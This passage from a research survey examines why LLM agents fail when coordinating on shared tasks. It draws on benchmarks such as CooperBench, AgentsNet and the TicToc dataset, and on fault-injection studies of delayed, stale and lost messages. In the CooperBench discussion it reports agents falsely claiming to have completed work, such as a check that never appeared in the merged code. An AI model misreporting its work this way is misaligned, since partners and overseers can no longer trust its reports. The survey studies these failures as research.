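Preventing conflicts also takes more tokens when agents collide more often. In a separate test, each redone piece of work required about one extra generation, so token use rose by roughly 11% when one attempt in ten failed validation and nearly doubled when nine in ten did. On three less extreme workloads, validation added at most about 8% to the average token cost, and locking raised it to at most 1.6 times the usual amount with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These overheads are much lower than those CoAgent reports for the older methods. In one of the three workloads, however, both methods discarded a reviewer's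 edit in every session, so the cost there was low partly because work was lost.

A stale read does not always change what an agent does. Khan took cases in which an agent had read an empty record shortly before another agent filled it in, and reran the agent's decision with the missing value supplied. The decision changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer judging a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer who could also consult the original ticket, and in none of 100 for an editor writing an independent definition. Khan suggests estimating this effect for each role, so that a system redoes the reviewer's work after a stale read but not the editor's.

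## Coding agents that message each other while they work

CoAgent and S-Bus rely on software around the agents to catch conflicts. A simpler arrangement is to let coding agents coordinate by messaging each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 652 programming tasks for pairs of agents.

Each task starts from one of 12 real open-source projects. Two agents each add one feature, and neither can see the description of the other's. Khatua and colleagues confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution, but the features usually affect the same parts of the code. The agents work in separate containers, each with its own copy of the project, and can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. As a baseline,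 the researchers gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, no messages | Two agents, free messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded a little more than half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Models that coded better alone did not always lose less when paired. MiniMax-M2 was the third-best model alone but lost the largest share of its success. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

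### Messages that arrive at once and are still too late

The messaging tool adds each message to the partner's prompt at the partner's next step, so the network causes almost no delay. The two right-hand columns of the table give a stronger reason to rule out network delay as a cause of failure. Banning messages altogether changed the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model, so a somewhat slower channel would probably have made little difference.

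With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks when they could communicate and 13.9% when they could not. According to CooperBench's documentation, communication reduced merge conflicts by about 30%. But when the ordinary merge failed, the evaluation tried to repair it, first by keeping both agents' lines and then with a small trained model. After these repairs, pairs that could not communicate succeeded as often as pairs that could. Agents had spent as much as a fifth of their steps on communication, and much of the benefit was avoiding conflicts that a merge tool could resolve anyway.

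The delays that mattered came from how the agents sent, read and used messages. With early versions of the prompt, many agents started coordinating only after they had begun writing code. When Khatua and colleagues explained in the prompt that the two branches would have to merge, most agents began coordinating during planning, but the prompt changes raised success only marginally.

Agents did not always answer each other's questions. In one failed run, an agent trying to resolve a conflict without losing either feature asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" The partner did not reply, and both continued on assumptions that might not match. The prompt included no timeout for replies, no default for when none came, and no rule for when an agent should stop and escalate.

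In another run, an agent had the update but did not use it. Agent A reported that it had renamed the function edit_file to edit_files, which now took a list of files. Agent B wrote that it would continue from "the current state I see", which still contained edit_file. After the merge, the program failed because it passed a list to code that expected one filename. This is almost the same fault as the renamed helper function in the example from Yang and colleagues, except that here agent B already had the update in its context.

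Rereading the file would not have helped agent B, because the agents' containers were separate and A's change existed only in A's copy. A freshness check has to look at the place where the change happened. B could learn of the change only from A's message, so it had to give that message more weight than the file it could open. Khatua and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with models' training, which teaches them to distrust claims they cannot verify.

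### What went wrong in the failed pairs

Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the main symptom in every failed run. Human experts checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48.

| Symptom | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Both agents wrote the same functionality | 33.2% |
| The agents chose incompatible designs | 29.7% |
| Repetitive messages crowded out useful ones | 14.7% |
| A question or request got no answer | 8.7% |
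| An agent made a claim its partner could not check | 4.3% |
| An agent reported work that was missing from the result | 3.7% |
| Four rarer symptoms | 5.6% |

Judged by symptoms alone, stale information explains very little. Work against an outdated interface, as in the edit_file case, is one of the rarer symptoms, at 1.3%. Another symptom, "timing dependency", makes up 1.1%, but it concerns the order of steps inside the finished program, such as correcting a photo's orientation before cropping it.

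The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted the causes into three groups. In 42% of the runs, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to share information or reach a decision, as with the unanswered question. Because the sample is small, the true figure for the largest group could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%.

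That largest group is the closest to a stale-information problem. The agent received the message, but its plan still reflected the situation before it. Comparing the two agents' actual code before either finished would probably catch many of these cases. Faster delivery or a version number on the message would not help.

### Messages that cross

Even an agent that reads and uses every message promptly can act on outdated information, because its partner is changing plans at the same time. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested networks of agents that can message only their neighbors. All the agents write at once, and each sees its neighbors' messages in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives its final answer.

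In one task, the agents had to divide themselves into groups so that no two neighbors shared a group. When an agent named Samuel saw that several neighbors had picked Group 2, it proposed moving to Group 3. By the next round, several neighbors had also proposed Group 3. One of them, Tyler, replied, "Messages definitely crossed." Each proposal had arrived on schedule, but the agent that sent it was responding to the previous round's proposals, which its neighbors had already abandoned.

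Two agents that react to each other at the same time can keep making the same choice, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. They can break the pattern by choosing at random. If each agent picks randomly between two free groups in every round until they differ, the chance that they are still together after four rounds is 1 in 16. Agents can also agree on who chooses first. In another run, an agent named Henry announced "PRIORITY: 42" and asked its neighbors for their numbers so that they could choose in numerical order. Two agents both picked 17, one opted out, and three ended up in different groups from the ones they had announced. CoAgent avoids this negotiation by fixing the order before the agents start.

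In a different task, the agents had to form pairs. In the second of five rounds, Kyle told Dorothy that it had just agreed to pair with Timothy, and Dorothy told Kyle that it was pursuing someone else. Neither of those pairings worked out. Kyle and Dorothy could still have paired with each other, but neither wrote to the other again, and both finished alone. In their final reasoning, each treated the other's refusal as current. Each knew that its own plan had fallen through but did not consider that the other's might have too. One more question in any later round would probably have revealed this.

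Agents also cannot respond to a message sent in the last round. In one case, three of four agents had correctly worked out that everyone in their network could talk to everyone else, and had agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, wrongly told the others that it was the only link between them and proposed a different plan. Two agents believed Jeremy and one kept to the original plan, so the group failed. Timing did not cause Jeremy's mistake, but an earlier message would have given the others a chance to correct it. A ban on changing the plan in the last round would have prevented this failure, but it would also block genuine corrections.

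Grötschla and colleagues selected these transcripts as examples, so the transcripts do not show how often messages cross. Crossing is also built into the design, because every reply takes a full round. Messages between asynchronous agents can also cross, whenever each agent sends a change before reading the other's.

### When teams talk, and through which channel

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded the time of each message and each file-tool operation in 1,902 coding runs. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly in teams of up to eight. They used one tool to send messages and another to collect them, so a message could go unread until its recipient decided to check.

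Teams of two agents sent about 6 messages per run, while teams of eight sent 71. Most of the increase came from agents contacting one another for the first time. With two agents, each sent the other about three messages. With eight, there were 56 possible sender-recipient pairs, which averaged only 1.27 messages each. When an agent sends a colleague only one early message about its plan, the colleague isn't told if the plan later changes.

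Pairs of agents usually made first contact early, but how early varied considerably. In one batch of eight-agent runs, 90% of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In another batch with the same prompts and model, this took three-fifths of the period. Destefanis and Aste did not capture the content of the messages in this analysis, so the timing shows when agents could have corrected one another, but not whether they needed to.

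Instead of sending repeated messages, an agent can write information to a shared file once, and any number of other agents can read it later. On a task where each agent held part of one specification, requiring teams of eight to coordinate through files cut their output tokens by about 42%. On a task where each agent's code fed the next agent's, the same rule increased output tokens by about 10%, because the teams were already passing most of their information through files.

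A file also suits an agent that is busy when the information first appears, because the agent can open the file when the information becomes relevant and read the latest version instead of an old message in its mailbox. But the writer still has to keep the file up to date, and files that several agents edit need protection against overwriting, such as the conditional writes and notices described earlier.

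On a chain of 16 programming steps, teams of eight and sixteen agents both sent about 47 messages per run, but the teams of sixteen sent most of theirs to everyone at once. Broadcasting leaves no agent out of an announcement, but it also sends every agent updates it does not need, which matters when deciding how often agents should report.

### Fewer conflicts or less waiting

Dividing the work in advance can spare a team much of this communication. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of one to five agents on three coding projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a program that draws an image. They split each project into 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent of one another, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on other subtasks. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in the other the agents chose their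 own while messaging each other.

| Median result | Assigned subtasks | Self-chosen subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The self-organizing teams ran into three kinds of conflict. Two or more agents edited the same file simultaneously, and one silently overwrote another's work. Agents replaced files that other agents had written in earlier rounds. Agents also began writing functions that depended on other agents' unfinished functions. None of these conflicts occurred when the researchers assigned the subtasks.

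A store with conditional writes could have rejected many of the overwrites, but it would not have stopped an agent from starting too early, because that agent's write doesn't conflict with any other. The write relies on code that does not exist yet, so the agent needs to check that its prerequisites are complete before it starts.

The median self-organizing team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, so it took about 14% longer. Besides repairing conflicts, these teams sent more messages and spent more rounds discussing what to do without finishing anything. Larger teams used more tokens without working faster.

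Even perfect coordination can speed up a team only as far as the work allows. Amdahl's law, a standard formula from parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup for n agents as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 when p is 0.9 and only 1.2 when p is 0.2. On the most serial projects, even a small amount of time lost to coordination can therefore make a team slower than one agent.

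The last row of the table shows the advantage of letting agents choose their own subtasks. An agent that takes much longer than the others is a straggler, and every agent that needs its result has to wait. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured straggling as the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average in each round. When agents choose for themselves, a faster agent can pick up the next subtask, whereas with fixed assignments no other agent takes over a slow agent's remaining work.

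Assigning the work thus reduced conflicts but increased waiting. In this study it was clearly the better choice, because the extra wait was only 1.2 seconds per round. Longer steps could change that. Suppose an agent normally takes one minute per round but has a 5% chance of taking ten. A single agent averages 1.45 minutes. If five such agents must all finish before the next round, at least one is slow in 23% of rounds, and the average round lasts about three minutes. Agents that could move on to other subtasks would avoid much of that wait.

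LLM agents could also handle a slow task as MapReduce does, by starting a backup run and accepting whichever run finishes first. The backup uses more tokens, and the task must be safe to run twice, as it is when an agent writes a function in a private copy of the project.

The results probably overstate the benefits of advance assignment somewhat. The researchers had designed the projects and knew every dependency, whereas a planner on a real project has to discover them as the work proceeds. An assignment can also become outdated when a subtask turns out to need something nobody expected. As a compromise, agents could choose from a shared list but be required to claim each subtask with a conditional write, which the list would accept only if the subtask was still free and its prerequisites were finished. This would stop two agents from claiming the same subtask and still let fast agents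 take on more work.

### Timing, broken promises or weak coding

Some of these failures may have little to do with timing. An agent that writes poor code will fail with or without a partner. If an agent never does what it promised, the promise becomes false when the work is due, no matter how quickly the message arrived.

The version of CooperBench that Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026 looks separately at pairs of features that the agents can each solve alone. The best models still failed on these about half the time when they worked together. Khatua and colleagues conclude that coding difficulty alone cannot explain the failures.

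This is good evidence, but an agent that has solved a task once may not solve it every time. If each agent independently succeeds 85% of the time on features it is able to solve, both succeed in only 72% of attempts. Unreliable coding could then explain more than half of a 50% failure rate. It could explain all of it only if each agent's success rate on those features were about 71%.

The October version also compares agents with human developers under the same constraints. Human pairs solved 9 out of 10 tasks, while agents solved 3 out of 10. The tasks can therefore be split between two workers who cannot see each other's code. The gap may reflect differences in programming skill as well as teamwork, because even a single agent assigned both features succeeded less than half the time in the January results.

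Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on the project, argues in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that the main obstacle is social intelligence rather than coding skill. One exchange from the benchmark supports this. An agent warned its partner that adding a section of code to both branches would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The partner's version of that part was wrong and replaced the correct one in the merge. The warning came in time and the partner evidently read it, so better timing would not have prevented the error.

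Unkept promises caused similar trouble. In one run, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the agent's branch, so it could not verify the report. The effect on the partner is much like that of stale information, because in both cases it relies on a description that does not match the code. A test of the merged code would catch the error whether the description was false from the start or had become outdated.

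Agents also talked at length without settling an important detail. Khatua and colleagues describe two agents that had to add different options to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. One agent said that an option called case_sensitive should be off by default, but the other later reported it as on, and neither noticed the contradiction.

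Destefanis and Aste found a starker example in an eight-step chain for calculating invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Every failure was over whether to round the amounts at each step or once at the end. The instructions required the agent calculating tax to pass on an unrounded figure and the agent formatting the invoice to round everything, yet the eight agents discussed rounding in every run and never agreed. With fewer agents, the same agent would handle both steps and have nothing to negotiate. These runs suggest that dividing the work at a different point can help more than improving communication across a bad division.

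A substantial part of the CooperBench gap comes from agents using messages late or not at all, and almost none comes from late delivery. The size of that part depends on whether an agent that ignores its partner's clear announcement counts as acting on stale information. Unkept promises and weak code account for much of the rest.

### Results from later in 2026

The January scores come from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three weaker models. Newer models write better code, which should raise the success rates of both pairs and single agents, but the gap between the two may not have narrowed. Among the five models tested, the better coders did not consistently keep a larger share of their single-agent success rate when they worked in pairs.

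Later evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With each model, self-organizing teams were slower and failed more tests than teams with assigned work. The October version of CooperBench still reports an average drop of at least 30% when agents work together. *SWE-Touch*, a test from August 2026 in which users change the code while an agent is working on it, found that current models are largely unable to detect such changes, reconcile conflicts and retest what the changes affect. These tests differ too much in tasks and models to show a trend, so it remains uncertain how much the newest models have reduced the problem.

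ParallACT, a set of coding tasks for pairs of agents from November 2026, could help answer this. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) explains that because ParallACT's creators chose tasks that require coordination, the results show how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise in practice. The creators also propose training agents on the tasks so that they learn to negotiate interfaces and decide who edits what without being prompted.

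## Delayed, stale and lost messages injected into agent workflows

Late delivery explained almost none of the failures in CooperBench, but hardly any messages there arrived late. To study the effects of late messages, researchers have to delay or damage messages on purpose, as testers have long done with conventional software. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 29,000 runs of agent workflows.

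### How the researchers altered the messages

The 100 tasks came from five settings: a simulated shop, an administration site and a discussion forum from the WebArena test; problems in real software projects from SWE-bench; and office jobs from TheAgentCompany. DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen performed the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in three ways. In the sequential workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow adds to this chain a direct path that carries a second copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, one supervisor gives the worker the task, checks the evidence and makes the decision.

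Software between the agents could interfere with messages at three points: the request to the worker, the result a tool returns, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it. Of the six faults in the main experiment, one removed the request and five affected the evidence handoff: the message was dropped, missed its deadline, was replaced by an earlier message, lost some of its contents, or had its meaning changed.

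The six fault conditions and a clean run for comparison make seven conditions. Running each one three times for every combination of task, workflow and model gave 18,900 runs. Of the 16,200 runs with a planned fault, 318 ended before the target message was due, which left 15,882 to analyze. Another 5,400 runs altered the observations, 3,780 disturbed the network itself, and 1,098 tested protections.

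Messages in the clean runs passed through the same software unchanged. The researchers could therefore match each faulted run with a clean one and separate the damage done by the fault from failures that would have happened anyway.

### What a slow network looks like to an agent

With a fixed network delay, the message reached the receiving agent late in 58.3% of runs, and the agent received a timeout instead in the other 41.7%. Irregular delays produced late messages and timeouts equally often. The split depends on how long the delay is compared with the deadline, so a system with a longer deadline would have more late messages and fewer timeouts.

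Lost packets, broken links and reset connections also caused timeouts, so an agent can't identify which fault occurred from a timeout alone.

Many network faults never reached the agents. In 36% of the runs with a disturbed network, the researchers recorded none of the symptoms they were tracking. Retries consistently produced duplicate messages, while duplicated packets did not. Agents therefore receive duplicates mostly because software resends requests, so requests need identifiers even on a good network.

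### Which failures gave no warning

About 80% of the runs with an altered message failed. Failure rates were fairly similar across faults, but the share of failures that were silent varied greatly. Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the workflow had neither rejected the message nor stopped. They calculated the silent share from the 8,335 failures with complete records.

| Fault | Runs that failed | Failures that were silent |
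|---|---|---|
| Message missed its deadline | 73.4% | 0% |
| Message lost | Between 73.4% and 85.5% | 2.3% for requests, 0% for evidence |
| Older message replayed | Between 73.4% and 85.5% | 10.0% |
| Meaning changed | Between 73.4% and 85.5% | 26.3% |
| Part of the content missing | 85.5% | 76.2% |

Stale replay caused silent failures much less often than partial content, which accounted for more than two-thirds of them. A partial message still looks valid and gives the next agent something to work with, whereas an agent that receives nothing usually cannot continue.

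The 10% figure for stale replay probably understates how often ordinary stale information goes unnoticed. The messages in this study carried a time, a version and a round number, so an agent could have recognized a replayed message by its old labels. When information becomes outdated after an agent reads it, as with the image that agent B copied to the canary, it has no old labels for the agent to notice.

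Stale replay could still be very harmful. It made up about a sixth of the faulted runs, and only 3.3% of the faulted sequential runs succeeded. Even if all of those successes had followed a stale replay, about 80% of the sequential runs with a stale replay would have failed.

### When an agent can look again

The same loss could do no harm at one point in a task and make the task fail at another. On the administration site, the worker repeatedly opened pages and read tables. The researchers removed one of these observations in 110 comparable runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. The worker later received another table in 82 of the runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed.

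When the researchers removed the evidence handoff from the same tasks, all 110 runs failed. The worker had finished browsing by then, and no run included another tool call.

The forum, software and office tasks offered no such opportunity, even earlier on. In these tasks, no run in the matched comparison succeeded after a request or an observation was lost, and Zhou and colleagues found no later step that fetched the missing information.

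An agent that rereads its sources as part of its normal work also has several chances to notice that its information is stale, while one that reads them once and then hands over its conclusions has none.

### Why a second path for the evidence helped

With faults present, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults at the evidence handoff. When that message was lost, switching from the sequential to the flat workflow turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures, raising the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, the difference was less than one percentage point, because the flat workflow's second path starts only after the worker has produced its evidence.

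Much of this advantage comes from the test design. The fault affected one copy of the evidence, while the direct path carried the other copy unchanged. In a follow-up test with 18 runs per condition, the flat workflow succeeded every time when its second path was intact and failed every time when the fault also affected that path.

A second path helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose each message is sent on two paths, and each path loses one message in 100. If the losses are unrelated, both copies are lost about once in 10,000 messages. If a tenth of the faults affect both paths, both copies are lost about once in 900. Two paths that use the same queue, or depend on the same overloaded model provider, may share most of their faults.

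A second path also helps less when a message arrives with wrong contents than when it doesn't arrive. When the meaning of the evidence was changed, the flat workflow's advantage over the sequential one was 42.3 points. Choosing between two conflicting accounts was probably harder for the deciding agent than using the only one it had.

Among runs with complete records, the flat workflow cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures only fell from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. About half of its remaining failures were silent, so a team that added a second path would have far fewer failures but would still miss almost as many as before.

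When information is stale, the deciding agent needs a new reading from the source, because a second copy of the same reading is just as out of date. If the worker read a price at 10:00 and the price changed at 10:01, both paths deliver the old price.

### Why changing the model helped little

Zhou and colleagues compared 1,408 faulted cases that all three models had attempted in all three workflows. Changing the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes mostly fixed different cases.

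The choice of model mattered more in the flat workflow, where a second copy of the evidence was available. Among the tasks that this workflow completed in clean runs, the faults caused failures in 36.8% to 61.6%, depending on the model. In the other two workflows, which have a single path, the figure was about 97% with every model. The small effect of the model there is unsurprising, because no model can reason from evidence it never received.

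A much stronger model might help more than these results suggest. Two of the three models tested were fairly small, and the workflows gave agents few opportunities to ask for missing information. A more capable agent that could question other agents or reread a page might recover more often.

### Protections and where they stopped working

The researchers tested two groups of protections on a smaller set of tasks. The first resends requests that got no response and suppresses duplicates, so that each action happens only once. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again from the source if it isn't.

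| Fault | Success without protection | Success with protection | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost | 0% | 100% | Resending |
| Message duplicated | 0% | 100% | Duplicate suppression |
| Content missing | 55.6% | 100% | Evidence check and a new reading |
| Identity in the evidence wrong | 50.0% | 100% | Evidence check and a new reading |
| Older message replayed | 100% | 100% | Nothing needed |

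Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending and duplicate suppression fixed 72 and evidence checks fixed the other 34, with no overlap. A system that only retries will therefore still have incomplete messages, and one that only checks content will still lose requests.

On the forum tasks, evidence checks raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when its meaning was changed. Runs without injected faults also succeeded 77.8% of the time, so the checks removed the damage from the faults but not the agents' ordinary mistakes.

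Fetching the evidence again worked only if the new copy arrived intact. In the sequential workflow, protection rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when it also affected the replacement. In the runs that were not rescued, the agents' actions on the website had succeeded, but the deciding agent never received evidence it could trust.

These checks can add little overhead. Rereading the source only after a failed check, instead of every time, cut two web requests from each clean run, or 15.4% of the requests in the sequential workflow and 13.3% in the flat one. The success rate and the number of model calls stayed the same.

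The checks also exposed errors that were not visible in the final results. In one set of tests on the flat workflow, every unprotected run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The second path corrected the outcome, but anyone reading the verifier's report would still have seen the wrong information.

It is still unclear whether the same protections work against stale information. Replayed messages did no harm in these tasks, so there was nothing for the protections to fix. A check for missing or inconsistent contents would also pass a message that is complete and consistent but out of date. Detecting such a message requires comparing it with the source, or at least with the source's version number.

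### What counted as a failure

Some runs counted as failures even though their final answer was correct. For tasks that depended on evidence, success could also require the expected evidence to reach the deciding agent and support the result. In one such run, on a forum task, the worker's message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it anyway.

This rule probably explains an odd result from the software tasks. In the flat workflow, only 3.1% of runs failed when the evidence had a changed meaning, while all of them failed when content was missing. If the rates measured only the quality of the final work, wrong evidence should have caused more failures. The shop tasks had the opposite pattern, with 99.6% failing after a change in meaning and 53.0% after a loss of content.

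A strict rule is reasonable because a correct answer without its evidence may be luck, and nobody can audit it later. But a user who cares only about the answer would count fewer failures than the study reports, especially for partial content, the fault with the highest failure rate and by far the most silent failures.

The main experiment also tested workflows with little protection. Losing the evidence handoff made the sequential workflow fail because no agent asked for it again. In the protection study, resending fixed every such loss. The 80% failure rate is best understood as the rate when no part of the system tries to repair the fault.

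### Two tests with much lower failure rates

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that agents coped well with timeouts. The benchmark tests single agents that call tools to book meetings, arrange travel, answer support requests and process orders. Faults affected roughly one tool call in six. When all the faults were timeouts, the agents completed 98.75% of their runs, compared with 97.5% when tools returned partial responses and 93.75% when tools refused calls because the agent had made too many.

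Gupta's results differ from the 73.4% failure rate for missed deadlines because Gupta's agent received an error message and could call the tool again, while Zhou and colleagues removed a message between agents in a workflow that often had no later step for fetching it. Each of Gupta's percentages comes from only 80 runs, so timeouts and refused calls differ by four failures. The agents used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

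ReliabilityBench defines stale data as a separate fault but reports no separate result for it. The success rate was 96.25% in a condition that mixed different faults, but stale data made up only 15% of them, too small a share to show how agents handle it.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents with 15 kinds of fault, but none delays a message or replaces it with an outdated one. The three communication faults send messages back to their sender, repeat them many times, or deliver them to the wrong agents. Jia and colleagues could test these three only in MetaGPT, a framework in which agents write software in a fixed sequence. MetaGPT still completed more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without faults, because its ordinary code filters messages by recipient and removes duplicates.

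In another of their tests, which more closely resembles a lost message, the researchers removed essential information from what one agent passed on. The Camel framework kept about 67% of its original successes, while MetaGPT kept more than 90%. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of past messages, so they could look up what was missing. This is separate evidence that a second source helps, from a system that was not designed for the test.

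Jia and colleagues also found a case in which the stronger model did much worse. They instructed a checking agent to trust another agent unconditionally, then added errors to that agent's work. The system kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more faithfully. So a stronger model may be less likely to question an outdated message if its instructions tell it to rely on other agents.

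### How common such faults are in practice

Fault injection shows what happens after a message goes wrong, but the researchers set how often messages go wrong. Suppose a workflow sends 20 messages and one message in 1,000 is lost. About 2% of runs would lose at least one message. If 80% of those runs failed as a result, lost messages would cause 1.6% of all runs to fail. At a loss rate of one in 100,000, that figure would be about 0.016%. Estimating how often messages are really lost requires records of agents doing ordinary work.

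The best-known collection of such records is the source of the 36.9% figure for "inter-agent misalignment". In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a classification called MAST from about 150 transcripts, which six experts examined closely. They then used an LLM to label 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks. The LLM was 94% accurate on a sample that people had also labeled.

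MAST lists 14 kinds of failure, none defined by when a message arrived or whether its contents were still current. Late or stale messages could have caused some of the repeated steps (15.7% of the labels) or lost context (2.8%), but both also have many other causes. In one example, an agent that knew the required username format never told its supervisor, and the login kept failing. The transcript would look much the same if the agent had sent the information and the message had been lost.

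The choice of frameworks also limits what MAST can show about timing. MetaGPT, which runs its agents in a fixed sequence, supplied 430 of the 1,642 transcripts. Agents that take turns have fewer chances to change something while another agent is still using it. This is consistent with Khan finding no stale generations in the records that could be converted. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

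A newer classification, from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), also has no timing category among its six main ones. It is based on 3,211 failed debates, in which agents exchange answers to a question over several rounds. This format leaves little room for late messages. The most common problem, present in 94.9% of the failed debates, was a failure to recover from mistakes. As in CooperBench, agents did not always use information that was delivered promptly, and they often kept a wrong answer after another agent had supplied a correction.

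Bug reports give a rough idea of how often developers run into timing problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects and identified 944 that concerned several agents working together. Of these, 22.0% were classed as problems with coordinating and running the agents, 14.7% as problems with memory and shared state, and only 2.6% as communication problems.

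Three of the more detailed types are the most relevant here:

| Type of problem | Reports | Share of 944 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see different versions of the shared state | 36 | 3.8% |
| Slow responses | 9 | 1.0% |
| Agents cannot connect to one another | 6 | 0.6% |

Together these come to 51 reports, or 5.4%. Two other types also involve timing. In one, actions from agents running in parallel arrive in an unexpected order. In the other, updates disappear when parallel agents' results are combined, which is the lost update from the warehouse example. Neither was among the two most common types in its category, so there were at most 40 reports of one and 36 of the other. Including both would raise the total to at most about 13%.

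Timing problems therefore probably account for between 5% and 13% of the reports. The range is rough because ordinary coding mistakes cause some of the cases where agents see different versions of the shared state, and some timeouts are in other categories. Rehman and colleagues collected the reports in November 2025, before many of the current models and frameworks existed.

The share of failures in actual use could be quite different. People report problems they notice, so silent failures are likely to be missing from the reports. Timing faults are also hard to reproduce, which makes them harder to diagnose and more likely to go unreported or be misclassified. Rehman and colleagues found that 27 of 128 unsolved reports involved problems that were difficult to reproduce.

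## Agents that do not notice how much time has passed

Information can go stale while an agent waits for its next turn, even when every message arrives promptly and intact. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a language model receives tokens as input, not elapsed time. Unless the surrounding software adds a date, that input is the same whether a conversation resumes after three seconds or three months.

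Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, describe two errors an agent can make when it does not notice how much time has passed. It may answer from an old tool result when it should have called the tool again, which can make the answer wrong. It may also repeat a call when nothing is likely to have changed, which wastes time and tokens and could book the same flight twice.

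### One conversation with three different gaps

Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc dataset from 76 scenarios, which they sorted by how fast the information in them changes. GPT-4o wrote conversations for each scenario from handmade examples, and 1,864 remained after automatic and manual checks. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user ends by asking something that the earlier result would answer if it were still true. For example, the agent books a flight and the user later asks whether the booking succeeded.

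The researchers made three versions of every conversation, identical except for the time that passes before the last message:

| Information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

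The gaps in the table are averages. Three minutes is short for baggage rules but fairly long for stock orders, so an agent has to weigh the elapsed time against how quickly the information changes, the two quantities in the staleness formula.

For each version, at least five people chose between calling the tool and answering directly, or said which way they leaned. The researchers kept only the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which the judges clearly agreed. They wanted a new call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. Dropping the doubtful cases should have made the test easier. The judges did not know whether the information had changed, so the scores measure agreement with human judgment, not whether the agent's answer was correct.

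The score is the average of two success rates:

score = ½ × (share of calls made when people wanted one + share of calls avoided when people did not)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%.

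Timestamps made most models call tools more often, both when people wanted a call and when they didn't, so the models reused fewer old results but repeated more calls needlessly. Suppose a model's call rate rises from 30% to 60% in cases where people wanted a call and from 20% to 45% in the others. It reuses far fewer old results, but its score rises only from 55% to 57.5% because the additional needless calls offset most of the gain.

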